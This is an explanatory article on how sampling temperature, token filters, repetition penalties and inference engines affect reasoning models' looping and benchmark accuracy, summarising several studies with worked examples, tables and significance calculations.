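In one AIME problem, the letters A to L are paired at random, each pair is written as a two-letter word with its letters in alphabetical order, and the six words are sorted alphabetically. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B correctly counted the possible pairings. It then kept restating that each word consists of its two letters in order, until the reply reached the length limit. A useful next step would have been to notice that the last word can contain G only if no two letters from H to L form a pair.

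Pipis and colleagues cut this reply just before the final loop and let both models continue from there. In five greedy continuations each, the student looped every time and the teacher, QwQ-32B, never did. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at T = 0.7 and asked GPT-5 whether each contained one of the key insights. GPT-5 found a key insight in 1 of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's. At T = 1, the counts were 8 and 32.

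They call this pattern risk aversion, although the term describes only the model's probabilities. A cyclic step, such as restating a fact, returns the reasoning to an earlier point and is easy to learn, while a step forward is hard to learn because it differs from problem to problem. Their Proposition 3.1 shows how a model can end up giving the cyclic step a higher probability even when the step forward is more probable in its training data.

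Suppose there are n equally common situations, each with its own correct step forward. In every situation, the training data take the correct step with probability 1 − p and the same cyclic step with probability p. Now suppose the model cannot tell the situations apart, so it must use the same probabilities in all of them. Call its probability for the cyclic step q_0 and its probability for the i-th forward step q_i. Training looks for the values that minimize the average loss:

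loss = −p log q_0 − ((1 − p) / n) Σ_i log q_i

Because the probabilities must add up to one, the minimum is at:

q_0 = p and q_i = (1 − p) / n

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, 1,000 pooled training examples contain 300 cyclic steps and 700 forward steps, 140 of each of five kinds. The model learns these frequencies, so it gives the cyclic step a probability of 0.30 and each kind of forward step 0.14. Greedy decoding picks the cyclic step, returns to the same situation and picks it again. If the model had learned the data perfectly, it would have given the correct step a probability of 0.70, and greedy decoding would have moved forward every time.

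The reversal happens whenever p is larger than (1 − p) / n. At p = 0.3, it happens with three or more indistinguishable situations. A small model that confuses many situations is therefore more prone to the reversal than a large model that confuses few, which fits the pattern in the table.

### What a higher temperature changes

Applying temperature to the learned probabilities shows why it breaks loops and what it leaves in place:

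| Temperature | Cyclic step | Correct forward step | Four wrong forward steps together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.56 |

At T = 0.2, the model still has a 35 percent chance of taking the cyclic step ten times in a row. At T = 0.5 that chance is below 0.1 percent, so the loop soon ends. But the model learned the same probability for the correct step and each of the four wrong steps outside the loop, so at any temperature most exits from the loop lead to a wrong step, from which the model has to recover. Even at an extremely high temperature, the chance of the correct step cannot exceed one in six, while its probability in the training data was 0.70.

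This predicts long replies at high temperatures, which the real models also produced. Raising the temperature removed most of the looping in the OpenThinker3 models, but their replies remained much longer than QwQ-32B's.

Pipis and colleagues tested the idea by training transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, from scratch on a small maze. The largest model had about 85 million parameters. In the maze, the start leads to a junction with five separate paths, one of which ends at the goal. In the training examples, each move goes one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3. Only the choice at the junction is hard, since every other point has a single way forward, so the numbers match the worked example.

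Under greedy decoding, the trained model went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.48 percent of mazes, compared with 20 percent for choosing a path at random. A higher temperature raised accuracy only to about 20 percent because the training examples had never shown a wrong path. Pipis and colleagues then added examples that sometimes explored a wrong path and came back. A model trained on these reached the goal 72.25 percent of the time at T = 1, but its routes averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

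Shorter paths made the choice at the junction easier to learn, and the loops almost disappeared. On a slightly harder version of this short-path maze, a 12-layer model did not loop under greedy decoding, while a 2-layer model returned from the junction to the start about 10 times per maze and a 1-layer model about 53 times. The maze was the same for all three, so the difference came from the size of the network. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which Pipis and colleagues retrained the maze models after fixing a fault in how training handled padding, the filler tokens that make examples equally long. The fault did not affect the AIME results.

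### Loops from small errors that recur

A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the maze, each training example follows one of the five paths, chosen at random, to the end and starts again if it was the wrong one. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.20. The trained model's probabilities were off by only around 0.05, but it tended to make the same errors each time it returned to the junction. The most likely path was the same on 80 percent of consecutive visits.

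Greedy decoding always takes the most probable path, however small its lead, so the engine chooses a path with a probability of 0.22 on every visit where the others are slightly less likely. With greedy decoding, the trained model visited its most-used path an average of 11.84 times per maze and reached the goal in only 44.43 percent of mazes. At the temperatures above 0 that Pipis and colleagues tried, the average fell to about 2.1 visits and accuracy rose to about 99 percent. Replies at T = 1 were also about as short as a perfect learner's, at 29.56 tokens against 29.92. Raising the temperature fully fixes the problem here because the learned probabilities were already nearly right.

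Training can also remove this kind of loop. When Pipis and colleagues lowered the probability of already-tried paths by 0.1 in the training examples, the model solved every maze under greedy decoding and never repeated a path.

OpenThinker3-1.5B behaved somewhat like this on an AIME problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several more times. Pipis and colleagues sampled 50 continuations from each model at T = 0.7, starting at the first contradiction. GPT-5 judged that the student corrected the mistake in 19 of its continuations and the teacher in all 50. That gap is too wide for a small error alone to explain, so the correction was probably also hard for the student to learn.

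### Why a loop is hard to leave

Once a loop begins, it strengthens itself. Pipis and colleagues plotted the probability of the likeliest next token in two looping replies and found that it rose towards 1 as the repetition continued. A model is therefore unlikely to escape late in a loop, even with sampling. For example, if each token in a repeating 30-token phrase has a probability of 0.99 at T = 1 and a single alternative token holds the rest, the chance of leaving the loop during one pass through the phrase is 26 percent at T = 1 and about 1.4 percent at T = 0.6.

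A small fraction of looping examples in the training data can produce this effect. Pipis and colleagues replaced one in a thousand maze examples with a route that looped between the start and the junction forever. At T = 0.2, in the version without exploration, the average number of returns from the junction to the start rose from 6.16 to 33.52, and accuracy fell from 19.83 to 9.95 percent. Ordinary training text contains some passages that repeat many times, which could also teach a language model to loop.

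*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause inside two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to weigh earlier tokens when they compute the next one. In both models, attention concentrated on the very beginning of the text and on the most recent tokens. In a loop, the most recent tokens are all repetitions, so they push the model towards repeating them.

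The reasoning also started to loop before the text did. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of eight reasoning models, and it flagged 64 to 76 percent of sentence loops before the text began to repeat. It also wrongly flagged 24 to 34 percent of normal replies.

### What the maze cannot show

In the maze, every step is a move between two points, and the researchers set the probability of each move. In a real chain of thought, a step may be a sentence that could take many forms. Nobody can list all the alternatives or determine how the training data divided probability among them, so p and n cannot be measured for a model like Qwen3-8B. Proposition 3.1 can explain why the model might loop under greedy decoding, but we cannot use it to predict how often the model will loop at T = 0.3. The proposition also assumes that the model cannot distinguish the situations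 at all, though real models usually can to some extent.

Real loops can also have several causes at once. Later in the same reply about numbers divisible by 22, the student got stuck listing combinations of three digits. When QwQ-32B continued greedily from that point, it looped in all five attempts, although it had escaped every time from the earlier point. Confused text may therefore cause even a stronger model to loop. The Phi-4 models' tendency to loop after finding the answer fits the risk-aversion account poorly, because no hard step remains. The gap between students and teachers is good evidence that learning errors matter, but it does not show which kind of error causes a given loop.

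### Newer and larger models

Greedy decoding remains common in tests of newer models. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) tested seven open reasoning models with greedy decoding on six sets of programming tasks, with an output limit of 32,000 tokens. On several of the harder sets, some models reached the limit while still reasoning on more than half of the tasks. A detector found a repeating loop in 94 percent of these cut-off replies. Among replies that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still reached an answer, 99 percent contained no loop, so long reasoning was not itself the problem.

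Three of the seven models were Qwen3 models, which Twist and colleagues ran with greedy decoding, the setting Qwen warns against. Qwen3-8B used up the limit while still reasoning on an average of 21.4 percent of tasks. The rate fell sharply with model size, and Qwen3-32B almost never ran out while reasoning on the easier sets. Twist and colleagues chose greedy decoding because it is common in code evaluation and keeps variance low. They acknowledge that other decoding settings could change the amount of looping, but they do not mention Qwen's warning. The 21.4 percent therefore describes Qwen3-8B at temperature 0, and the rate at the recommended 0.6 could be much lower.

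Duan and colleagues varied the settings. They wrote LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks that invite loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits and logic puzzles with many interlocking statements. They counted repeated sentences and repeated digits separately. The table shows the share of replies with each kind of loop:

| Model | Sentence loops at T = 0.1 / 0.6 / 1.0 | Digit loops at T = 0.1 / 0.6 / 1.0 |
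|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61% / 45% / 4% | 31% / 17% / 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45% / 36% / 2% | 21% / 14% / 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10% / 10% / 2% | 25% / 19% / 9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8% / 4% / 1% | 33% / 26% / 18% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 18% / 9% / 4% | 45% / 14% / 21% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 33% / 13% / 9% | 20% / 28% / 39% |

Sentence loops became rare at T = 1.0 in most of these models, as in the AIME experiment, but digit loops persisted and became more common in Phi-4-reasoning. Duan and colleagues changed other settings besides temperature across the three runs. They raised top-k from 5 to 15 to 30 and lowered top-p from 0.95 to 0.9 after the first run, with a repetition penalty of 1.1 throughout. The falling rates therefore come from the combination of settings.

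The digit counts may also include correct answers. Duan and colleagues count a run of repeating digits as a loop once it exceeds 500 tokens, reasoning that no task needs more than 500 digits. But one of their sample tasks asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer contains 700 zeros in a row, which would count as a loop for any model that writes one digit per token.

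Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in a family loop less, as did Twist and colleagues, but Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and model size. In the Qwen3 family, digit loops rose with size while sentence loops fell, so adding the two together hides the fall in sentence loops, which are closer to what Pipis and colleagues describe.

Duan and colleagues also tested closed models at their default API settings. With thinking on, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each produced sentence loops on two of the 700 LoopBench tasks (0.29 percent). Neither looped on any of the 30 AIME problems from 2025. Both models are now more than a year old, and defaults differ between companies, so these rates are weak evidence of how a current flagship model would behave under greedy decoding.

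A higher temperature does not always prevent loops in newer open models. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, tested Google's Gemma 4 models on requests for long factual lists, at a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64. When they asked the smallest model, E2B, for all 88 constellations with thinking off, it looped in 7 of 8 replies. In one of those replies, the first 47 entries were mostly correct, and entries 48 to 88 were all Volans. The 31B model looped in 5 of 8 replies when asked for the episodes of *The Wire* with thinking on, and in none with thinking off.

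Lazaridis and colleagues chose most of these requests because they cause loops, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use. On another set of prompts, mostly reworded versions of the same requests, the four Gemma models looped in 46 of 384 replies. Changing a few components in the models' weights reduced that to 12 without a statistically detectable loss on general benchmarks. The sampling settings were the same before and after this change, which suggests that much of the problem comes from what the models have learned.

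When the two larger models could write longer replies, some of the remaining failures took another form, in which the models kept rewording the same uncertain fact for thousands of tokens without settling on an answer. Lazaridis and colleagues suspect that the models lack the fact they are trying to recall, though their experiments do not establish this. If the models do lack it, changing the temperature would not supply it.

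## Controlled tests of temperature and token filtering

Temperature can change scores even when a model does not loop. To measure this, researchers keep the model, questions and prompt the same and change only the sampling settings. Some have found no effect from a change in temperature, while others have found large losses or modest gains from similar changes. The results differ mainly because the experiments used different models, numbers of questions and scoring rules.

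### Early results and newer ones

Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, gave nine popular models a multiple-choice exam they assembled from standard benchmarks. They tested five prompting techniques at temperatures from 0.0 to 1.6 and found no statistically significant change in accuracy between 0.0 and 1.0. The result appeared to hold across models, prompting techniques and subjects, which suggested that evaluators can ignore temperature at or below 1.0.

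Shi and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion the same year in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, a survey of rules for choosing each token. They found that the best rule changes with the task and the model, as La Rosa (2026) reports in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*.

Newer tests are consistent with Renze and Guven's results for some models. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 on 1,094 knowledge questions for four recent open models. The share of questions with complete recall changed by at most 0.46 percentage points for any model. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it was 15.81 percent at T = 0 and 16.00 percent at T = 1. McNemar's test, which counts only the questions whose result differs between the two settings, found no significant change for any model (p ≥ 0.53).

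Temperature does affect other models' scores, and the direction of the effect can depend on whether they reason first. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested six models on mechanical-engineering tasks at twelve temperatures from 0 to 1. Two Gemma 4 models' scores hardly changed. The other models' scores fell as the temperature rose when they answered without reasoning, but gpt-oss-20b's scores rose with temperature when it reasoned at medium effort.

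Fewer loops can explain why a higher temperature sometimes raises accuracy. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B with its weights compressed to 2 bits each. Moving from greedy decoding to T = 0.6 raised accuracy from 60.6 to 65.0 percent and reduced the share of replies with loops from 28.8 to 18.0 percent. The same compression damaged Qwen3-8B so badly that its accuracy was 16 to 17 percent at both temperatures.

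### How large a gap chance can produce

Epoch AI, a research organization that benchmarks AI models, tested gpt-oss at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 four-option science questions. Average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent across the settings, and Epoch AI judged the differences not statistically significant.

A standard error shows why. It measures how far a score typically lands from the model's true accuracy by chance. For a true accuracy of 77 percent and 198 questions, one run has a standard error of:

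√(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) = 0.030, or about 3 points

Scores of 74 and 80 percent are each one standard error, or 3 points, from 77. Chance affects both scores, so the standard error of the difference between two runs is larger, at 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points. The 6-point gap is 1.4 times that, below the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. Two runs with the same true accuracy would differ by 6 points or more about 16 percent of the time.

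Picking the highest and lowest of several scores widens the gap further. With four settings of equal true accuracy, the best and worst single runs would differ by about 6 points on average. A test would need about 380 questions for a 6-point gap between two chosen settings to reach significance, and about 1,500 for a 3-point gap.

The formula treats the questions as a random sample from a larger pool. When two settings are tested on the same 198 questions, an unusually hard or easy selection affects both scores, so the gap should vary less than the formula implies. Averaging several runs also reduces the variation, but Epoch AI does not state how many runs it averaged for each score. It does report that scores varied within a similar range even with the same implementation, which supports its conclusion. Even if the 6-point gap were significant, it would not measure the effect of temperature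 alone, because the prompts also changed.

In small tests, chance differences can also make one temperature look optimal. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) scored 156 replies at each of four temperatures. Of these, 49 were correct at T = 0, 50 at 0.4, 50 at 0.7 and 46 at 1.0. The paper describes this as a peak at moderate temperatures, but the lead over greedy decoding (T = 0) is one reply, or 0.6 percentage points, and the standard error of each score is about 3.7 points.

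### Where accuracy collapses

La Rosa tested thirteen open models of 1.7 to 12 billion parameters at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. The tasks were 50 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 50 from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. Each model answered every question three times at each temperature, with thinking off. The token limit was 512 on GSM8K and 1,024 on MMLU-Pro. All main runs used llama.cpp and the same prompts and scoring program.

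Between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, with no filter, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro. The other seven lost at most 10. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are similar in size but fall on opposite sides of this divide:

| Model | Test | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 | Loss from 0.7 to 1.3 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Pro | 48.0% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 38.0 points (28.0 to 48.0) |
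| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 77.3% | 80.0% | 47.3% | 30.0 points (21.3 to 39.3) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Pro | 65.3% | 66.0% | 58.0% | 7.3 points (−1.3 to 16.0) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 92.7% | 87.3% | 88.7% | 4.0 points (0.7 to 8.0) |

La Rosa calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing 50 questions at random from the original 50, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the loss each time. Each draw keeps the three replies to a question together, so they don't count as independent evidence.

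Llama-3.1-8B lost accuracy mainly because more of its replies hit the token limit before finishing. On MMLU-Pro, 11 percent of its replies reached the limit at T = 0.7 and 86 percent at T = 1.3. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose only from 2 to 9 percent. La Rosa had Claude Fable 5.1 label a sample of replies without telling it which model or temperature had produced them. Of the sampled Llama replies that hit the limit, all eight at T = 1.3 had turned into incoherent text, while all eight at T = 0.7 were coherent reasoning that was cut off.

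The Llama replies that finished properly at T = 1.3 were as accurate as greedy decoding on the same questions, at 78.9 percent, though there were only 19. This suggests that each token has a small chance of derailing the reply, so longer replies derail more often. If that chance were 0.5 percent, about 14 percent of replies would finish without derailing at the median MMLU-Pro length for T = 0.7 (398 tokens), compared with about 35 percent at the median GSM8K length (212 tokens). At T = 1.3, Llama-3.1-8B stayed within the limit in 14 percent of its MMLU-Pro replies and 49 percent of its GSM8K replies.

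Llama-3.2-3B lost 36 points on MMLU-Pro when La Rosa ran its uncompressed weights through Hugging Face's library and 37 points when the compressed version ran in llama.cpp, so neither the engine nor the compression caused the collapse. Training after the base model is built does affect the size of the loss. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model but went through different later training, and they lost 19 and 38 points respectively. Recent models can still lose many points. Among models from 2026, Qwen3.5-9B lost 29 points and Gemma 4 E4B lost 5.

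The first 50 MMLU-Pro questions are all about business, so La Rosa repeated the test on 50 questions spread across all 14 subjects. Llama-3.1-8B lost 43 points and Qwen2.5-7B lost 6. Llama's loss was clearly larger, but 50 questions are too few to estimate either loss precisely.

### What filtering adds

La Rosa then added one filter at a time to plain temperature sampling, using the values that the filters' own papers used: a top-p of 0.95, a top-k of 40 or a min-p of 0.05. Each filter acted after temperature. The table gives the change in MMLU-Pro accuracy in points, with 95 percent intervals, pooled over four levels of weight compression:

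| Model | Temperature | Top-p 0.95 | Top-k 40 | Min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | +3.5 (0.3 to 7.0) | +3.3 (−0.5 to 7.5) | +3.3 (−0.7 to 8.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | +6.3 (1.8 to 11.3) | +3.7 (−1.3 to 8.7) | +11.2 (6.7 to 16.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 | +9.0 (5.2 to 13.3) | +19.8 (13.8 to 26.7) | +32.5 (24.7 to 41.0) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.7 | +3.0 (0.5 to 5.8) | +0.0 (−2.7 to 2.7) | −1.2 (−4.5 to 2.2) |
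| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | +1.5 (−1.8 to 5.0) | +0.3 (−2.0 to 2.7) | +2.2 (−0.8 to 5.3) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3 | +5.0 (1.7 to 8.3) | −0.7 (−3.8 to 2.3) | +2.0 (−1.7 to 6.5) |

The filters improved Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy most where high temperature had reduced it most. At T = 1.3, min-p raised its accuracy from 7.0 to 39.5 percent, still well below the 54.0 percent it reached with greedy decoding. High temperature had reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy only slightly, so the filters made little difference.

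The 3.0-point gain from top-p on Qwen2.5-7B at T = 0.7 is probably due to chance. La Rosa made 96 such comparisons at T = 0.7 and 1.0 on the six models that kept their accuracy, and only this one had an interval entirely above zero. If no filter had any effect, about two of the 96 intervals would be above zero by chance. The experiment cannot rule out a modest benefit, since its upper bound on the largest gain among those comparisons is 9 points.

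For Llama-3.1-8B, the choice of filter affects scores within the range of common defaults. The developer's file recommends a temperature of 0.6, but if an engine doesn't use the file and falls back to 1.0 without filters, the model would score about 40 percent on these questions. Adding min-p at the same temperature raises the score to about 51 percent. Because llama.cpp turns on top-k, top-p and min-p by default, two teams that both report "temperature 1.0" could publish scores about 10 points apart.

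The order in which an engine applies temperature and token filters also affects scores. With a top-p of 0.95 at T = 1.3, Llama-3.1-8B scored 16.0 percent on MMLU-Pro when temperature was applied first and 37.5 percent when top-p was applied first. At T = 0.7 and 1.0, reversing the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points for the seven models in the main experiment.

These results help reconcile earlier claims about min-p. Nguyen and colleagues reported accuracy gains on Mistral-7B at temperatures of 1.5 and above. La Rosa found that at those temperatures, even models that had kept their accuracy at T = 1.3 collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B lost 40 points on MMLU-Pro at T = 1.5 and 65 points at T = 2.0, which left it with no correct answers. A filter therefore has a lot of lost accuracy to recover at these temperatures. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) reanalysed min-p in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, trying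 the same number of settings for every filter, and could not distinguish its gains from those of the others.

Ding and colleagues report an even wider gap for min-k, their filter on raw logits. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 59.4 percent with min-k at T = 10 and 0 percent with top-p. At T = 1.0, however, their GSM8K results for top-k, top-p and min-p are within a point of each other. The choice of filter therefore matters far less at ordinary settings than at T = 10.

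La Rosa's findings apply to small models that answer without a separate thinking phase. In a check on 25 questions per task with thinking on, Qwen3-8B fell from 56 to 46 percent on MMLU-Pro between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3. With thinking off, it lost only about 3 points on the larger question set. Long reasoning may therefore make an otherwise stable model more sensitive to high temperatures.

### How temperature affects single questions

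A benchmark average can stay flat while the results on individual questions change a great deal. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured those changes question by question. Their models were gpt-oss-20b, Mistral 7B Instruct and the 0.6B and 8B versions of Qwen3. The questions came from three sources:

- LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems
- MATH-500
- Hi-ToM, multiple-choice questions about what one person believes another person believes

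For each question, they typically drew 1,500 replies at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2. At a success rate near 50 percent, 1,500 replies give a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

Orly and colleagues define a question's temperature profile as the model's success rate on it at each temperature. At T = 0, the model gives the same "greedy" reply every time, apart from rounding errors, so the success rate is either 0 or 1. At very high temperatures, the text turns to noise and the rate falls towards zero. Nearly every profile starts at 1 and declines if the greedy reply is right, or starts at 0, rises to a single peak and then falls if it is wrong.

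On many questions that a model gets wrong with greedy decoding, accuracy peaks just above T = 0. These are easy questions where the most likely token happens to lead to a mistake, and a little randomness is enough to avoid it. Other questions need a higher temperature before any correct reply appears.

The curve-fitting method allows only one peak, so the smooth curves alone do not prove that profiles have this shape. The measured rates are stronger evidence because they departed from the pattern on only a negligible fraction of questions, usually by amounts that chance could explain.

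Raising the temperature lowers a model's success rate on questions that it gets right with greedy decoding and can raise it on questions that greedy decoding gets wrong, so the two effects can cancel in the overall score. With one attempt at each question, Qwen3-8B solved 58.5 percent of the LiveCodeBench questions in the analysis at T = 0.1 and 57.3 percent at T = 1.0. A test like Renze and Guven's would show almost no effect of temperature here, even though the model's chances on individual questions had changed.

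Harder questions tend to work at a narrower range of temperatures. Orly and colleagues define hardness as the number of attempts needed for a 63 percent chance of at least one correct reply:

H = −1 / ln(1 − P)

Here P is the success rate of one attempt at the best temperature. A question with P = 0.1 has a hardness of about 9.5, and one with P = 0.01 has a hardness of about 99.5. The researchers then measured the range of temperatures at which a question keeps at least half of its best success rate. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, this range shrank by about 0.4 for every tenfold increase in hardness. For Mistral 7B, it shrank by only 0.05, and the results were so scattered that hardness explained almost none of the variation.

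### One reply, the best of several or a majority vote

The best temperature also depends on how the evaluator turns replies into a score. The simplest rule scores one reply per question. Another, called pass@K, draws K replies and counts the question as solved if at least one is correct. It suits programming, where tests can pick out the working solution. A third takes the answer that most replies give. If one reply is correct with probability P, the chance of solving the question under pass@K is:

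1 − (1 − P)^K

Take a test of two questions with made-up success rates. The greedy reply is right on the first question and wrong on the second. The last three columns give the average score on the test, with a vote that needs at least three correct replies out of five:

| Temperature | Success rate, question 1 | Success rate, question 2 | One reply | Best of five | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
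| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Moderate | 0.90 | 0.20 | 55% | 84% | 52% |
| High | 0.50 | 0.30 | 40% | 90% | 33% |

At temperature 0, extra replies are copies and add nothing. The best-of-five score is highest at the high temperature, because one correct reply is enough. A majority vote of five replies raises a success rate of 0.90 to 0.99 by removing occasional mistakes, but it lowers a rate of 0.20 to 0.06 because it also removes occasional correct replies. At the high temperature, the vote does worse than a single reply.

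How much accuracy a vote loses also depends on how the wrong replies are distributed. If they are scattered over many different answers, the correct answer can come first with less than half of the votes. Orly and colleagues measured pass@K but not voting, so this arithmetic shows only the mechanism for votes.

Their measurements for pass@K follow the same pattern as the example. These are the shares of LiveCodeBench questions that Mistral 7B solved:

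| Temperature | One reply | Best of 16 | Best of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.8% | 26.6% | 37.3% |
| 0.3 | **18.6%** | 38.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.8 | 16.4% | **47.5%** | 87.9% |
| 1.0 | 14.3% | 46.6% | **89.1%** |
| 1.5 | 5.2% | 27.3% | 65.9% |

Orly and colleagues excluded questions that the model solved in fewer than one in a thousand attempts at its best temperature, which left 359 of the 975 programming problems. The scores are therefore higher than they would be on the full benchmark. If the excluded problems counted as failures, the 18.6 percent would be about 7 percent.

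When a model gets one reply per question, its score depends mostly on questions it usually gets right, and a higher temperature makes it miss some of them. When it gets many replies, it solves those questions anyway, and the score depends on harder ones. Suppose a higher temperature lowers the success rate on an easy question from 90 to 70 percent and raises it on a hard question from 5 to 8 percent. With one reply, the model loses 20 percentage points on the easy question and gains 3 on the hard one. With 16 replies, the chance of at least one correct answer stays near 100 percent on the easy question and rises from 56 to 74 percent on the hard one.

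Orly and colleagues show mathematically that an extra attempt helps most on questions whose hardness is about equal to K. Questions that are much easier or much harder barely affect the choice of temperature. In 10 of their 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the best temperature was higher for the best of 1,024 replies than for one reply. Each cell gives the best temperature for one reply, the best of 16 and the best of 1,024:

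| Model | LiveCodeBench | MATH-500 | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.9 / 0.8 / 0.9 | 0.2 / 0.8 / 1.2 | 1.125 / 1.275 / 1.575 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.3 / 0.8 / 1.0 | 0.2 / 0.5 / 0.7 | 1.425 / 1.575 / 1.875 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1 / 1.2 / 1.3 | 0.9 / 1.0 / 1.0 | 2.5 / 3.0 / 3.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.7 / 0.7 / 0.7 | 0.2 / 0.6 / 1.0 | 1.05 / 1.2 / 1.575 |

The high values for Hi-ToM come partly from the choice of questions. Orly and colleagues kept only questions on which the model's best success rate in a first round was below 30 percent. Each question has 15 options, so a random guess is right about 7 percent of the time. A model that confidently picks a wrong option can gain from randomness alone, so the table doesn't justify running an ordinary multiple-choice test at T = 2.5.

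The MATH-500 and Hi-ToM columns also have limits, because the Qwen3 models ran with thinking off and gpt-oss-20b started its replies in the part meant for final answers. A value such as 0.2 for gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500 therefore doesn't apply to a model that reasons at length before answering, since a low temperature can make such a model loop.

Although the best temperature varies so much between questions, using several temperatures is not always better than using one. Suppose two hard questions have their highest success rates at different temperatures. An evaluator can split K attempts evenly between those temperatures or make all K at a compromise temperature in between. Splitting gives each question half as many useful attempts, so it is better only if the success rate at a question's best temperature is more than twice the rate at the compromise.

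Most questions of similar difficulty share enough good temperatures that splitting attempts among several temperatures gains little. For gpt-oss-20b on LiveCodeBench with 16 attempts, the ideal mix of temperatures solved 4.5 percent more questions than spreading the attempts evenly over all temperatures, and the best single temperature matched the ideal mix. Using the same temperature regardless of the number of attempts fell about 10 percent behind the ideal mix at some attempt counts.

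An evaluator who tunes the temperature on single replies and then reports the best of several can understate a model's ability. With one reply, Qwen3-8B scored highest on LiveCodeBench at T = 0.1, about 1.4 points above its score at T = 1.2. With the best of 16 replies, it scored 67.4 percent at T = 0.1 and 79.9 percent at T = 1.2.

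## Controlled tests of penalties, output limits and reasoning effort

Besides temperature, researchers have varied the repetition penalty, the output-token limit and the reasoning effort. Some of these changes moved scores by more than ten points.

### What a default penalty of 1.1 cost

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, David Pape, Jonathan Evertz and Lea Schönherr ran five models on five inference engines (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama) and compared the scores with those from Hugging Face's Transformers library. The models had 4 to 30 billion parameters, and two were reasoning models. Every engine used greedy decoding, the same 16-bit number format, the same type of GPU and prompts the researchers formatted themselves. Replies were limited to 2,048 tokens, or 32,768 for the reasoning models.

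With all of this fixed, the engines should have produced nearly identical scores, and most did on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek R1's replies, scored about 78 percent on Transformers, llama.cpp, SGLang and vLLM, but 73.5 percent on LMDeploy and 61.9 percent on Ollama. Llama 3.1 8B scored about 84 percent on every engine except Ollama, where it scored 74.3 percent.

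To find the causes, the researchers changed one feature of an engine at a time and ran the tests again. The table gives the resulting change in accuracy on Ollama, in percentage points:

| Change to Ollama | Test | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition penalty from 1.1 to 1.0 | GSM8K | +1.67 | +11.67 | 0.00 |
| Repetition penalty from 1.1 to 1.0 | GPQA-Diamond | +2.02 | +1.52 | 0.00 |
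| Extra start token removed | GSM8K | +8.34 | +7.35 | does not apply |
| Extra start token removed | GPQA-Diamond | +4.55 | +2.02 | does not apply |
| Prefix caching off | GSM8K | −1.06 | −0.47 | −0.23 |
| Prefix caching off | GPQA-Diamond | +1.01 | +3.54 | −1.01 |

Ollama applied a repetition penalty by default. With the penalty switched off, the distilled DeepSeek model answered about 154 more GSM8K questions correctly, and Llama about 22 more.

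In a separate fault, Ollama added a start token, a special marker used at the beginning of the text for many models, to prompts that were already complete. Qwen3 4B's prompt format has no start token, so this fault does not apply to it. For Llama, the extra token lowered the GSM8K score five times as much as the penalty did.

Prefix caching causes numerical drift. To save time, the engine stores its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them. This changes the order in which it adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. Unlike the penalty and the start token, drift raised some scores and lowered others.

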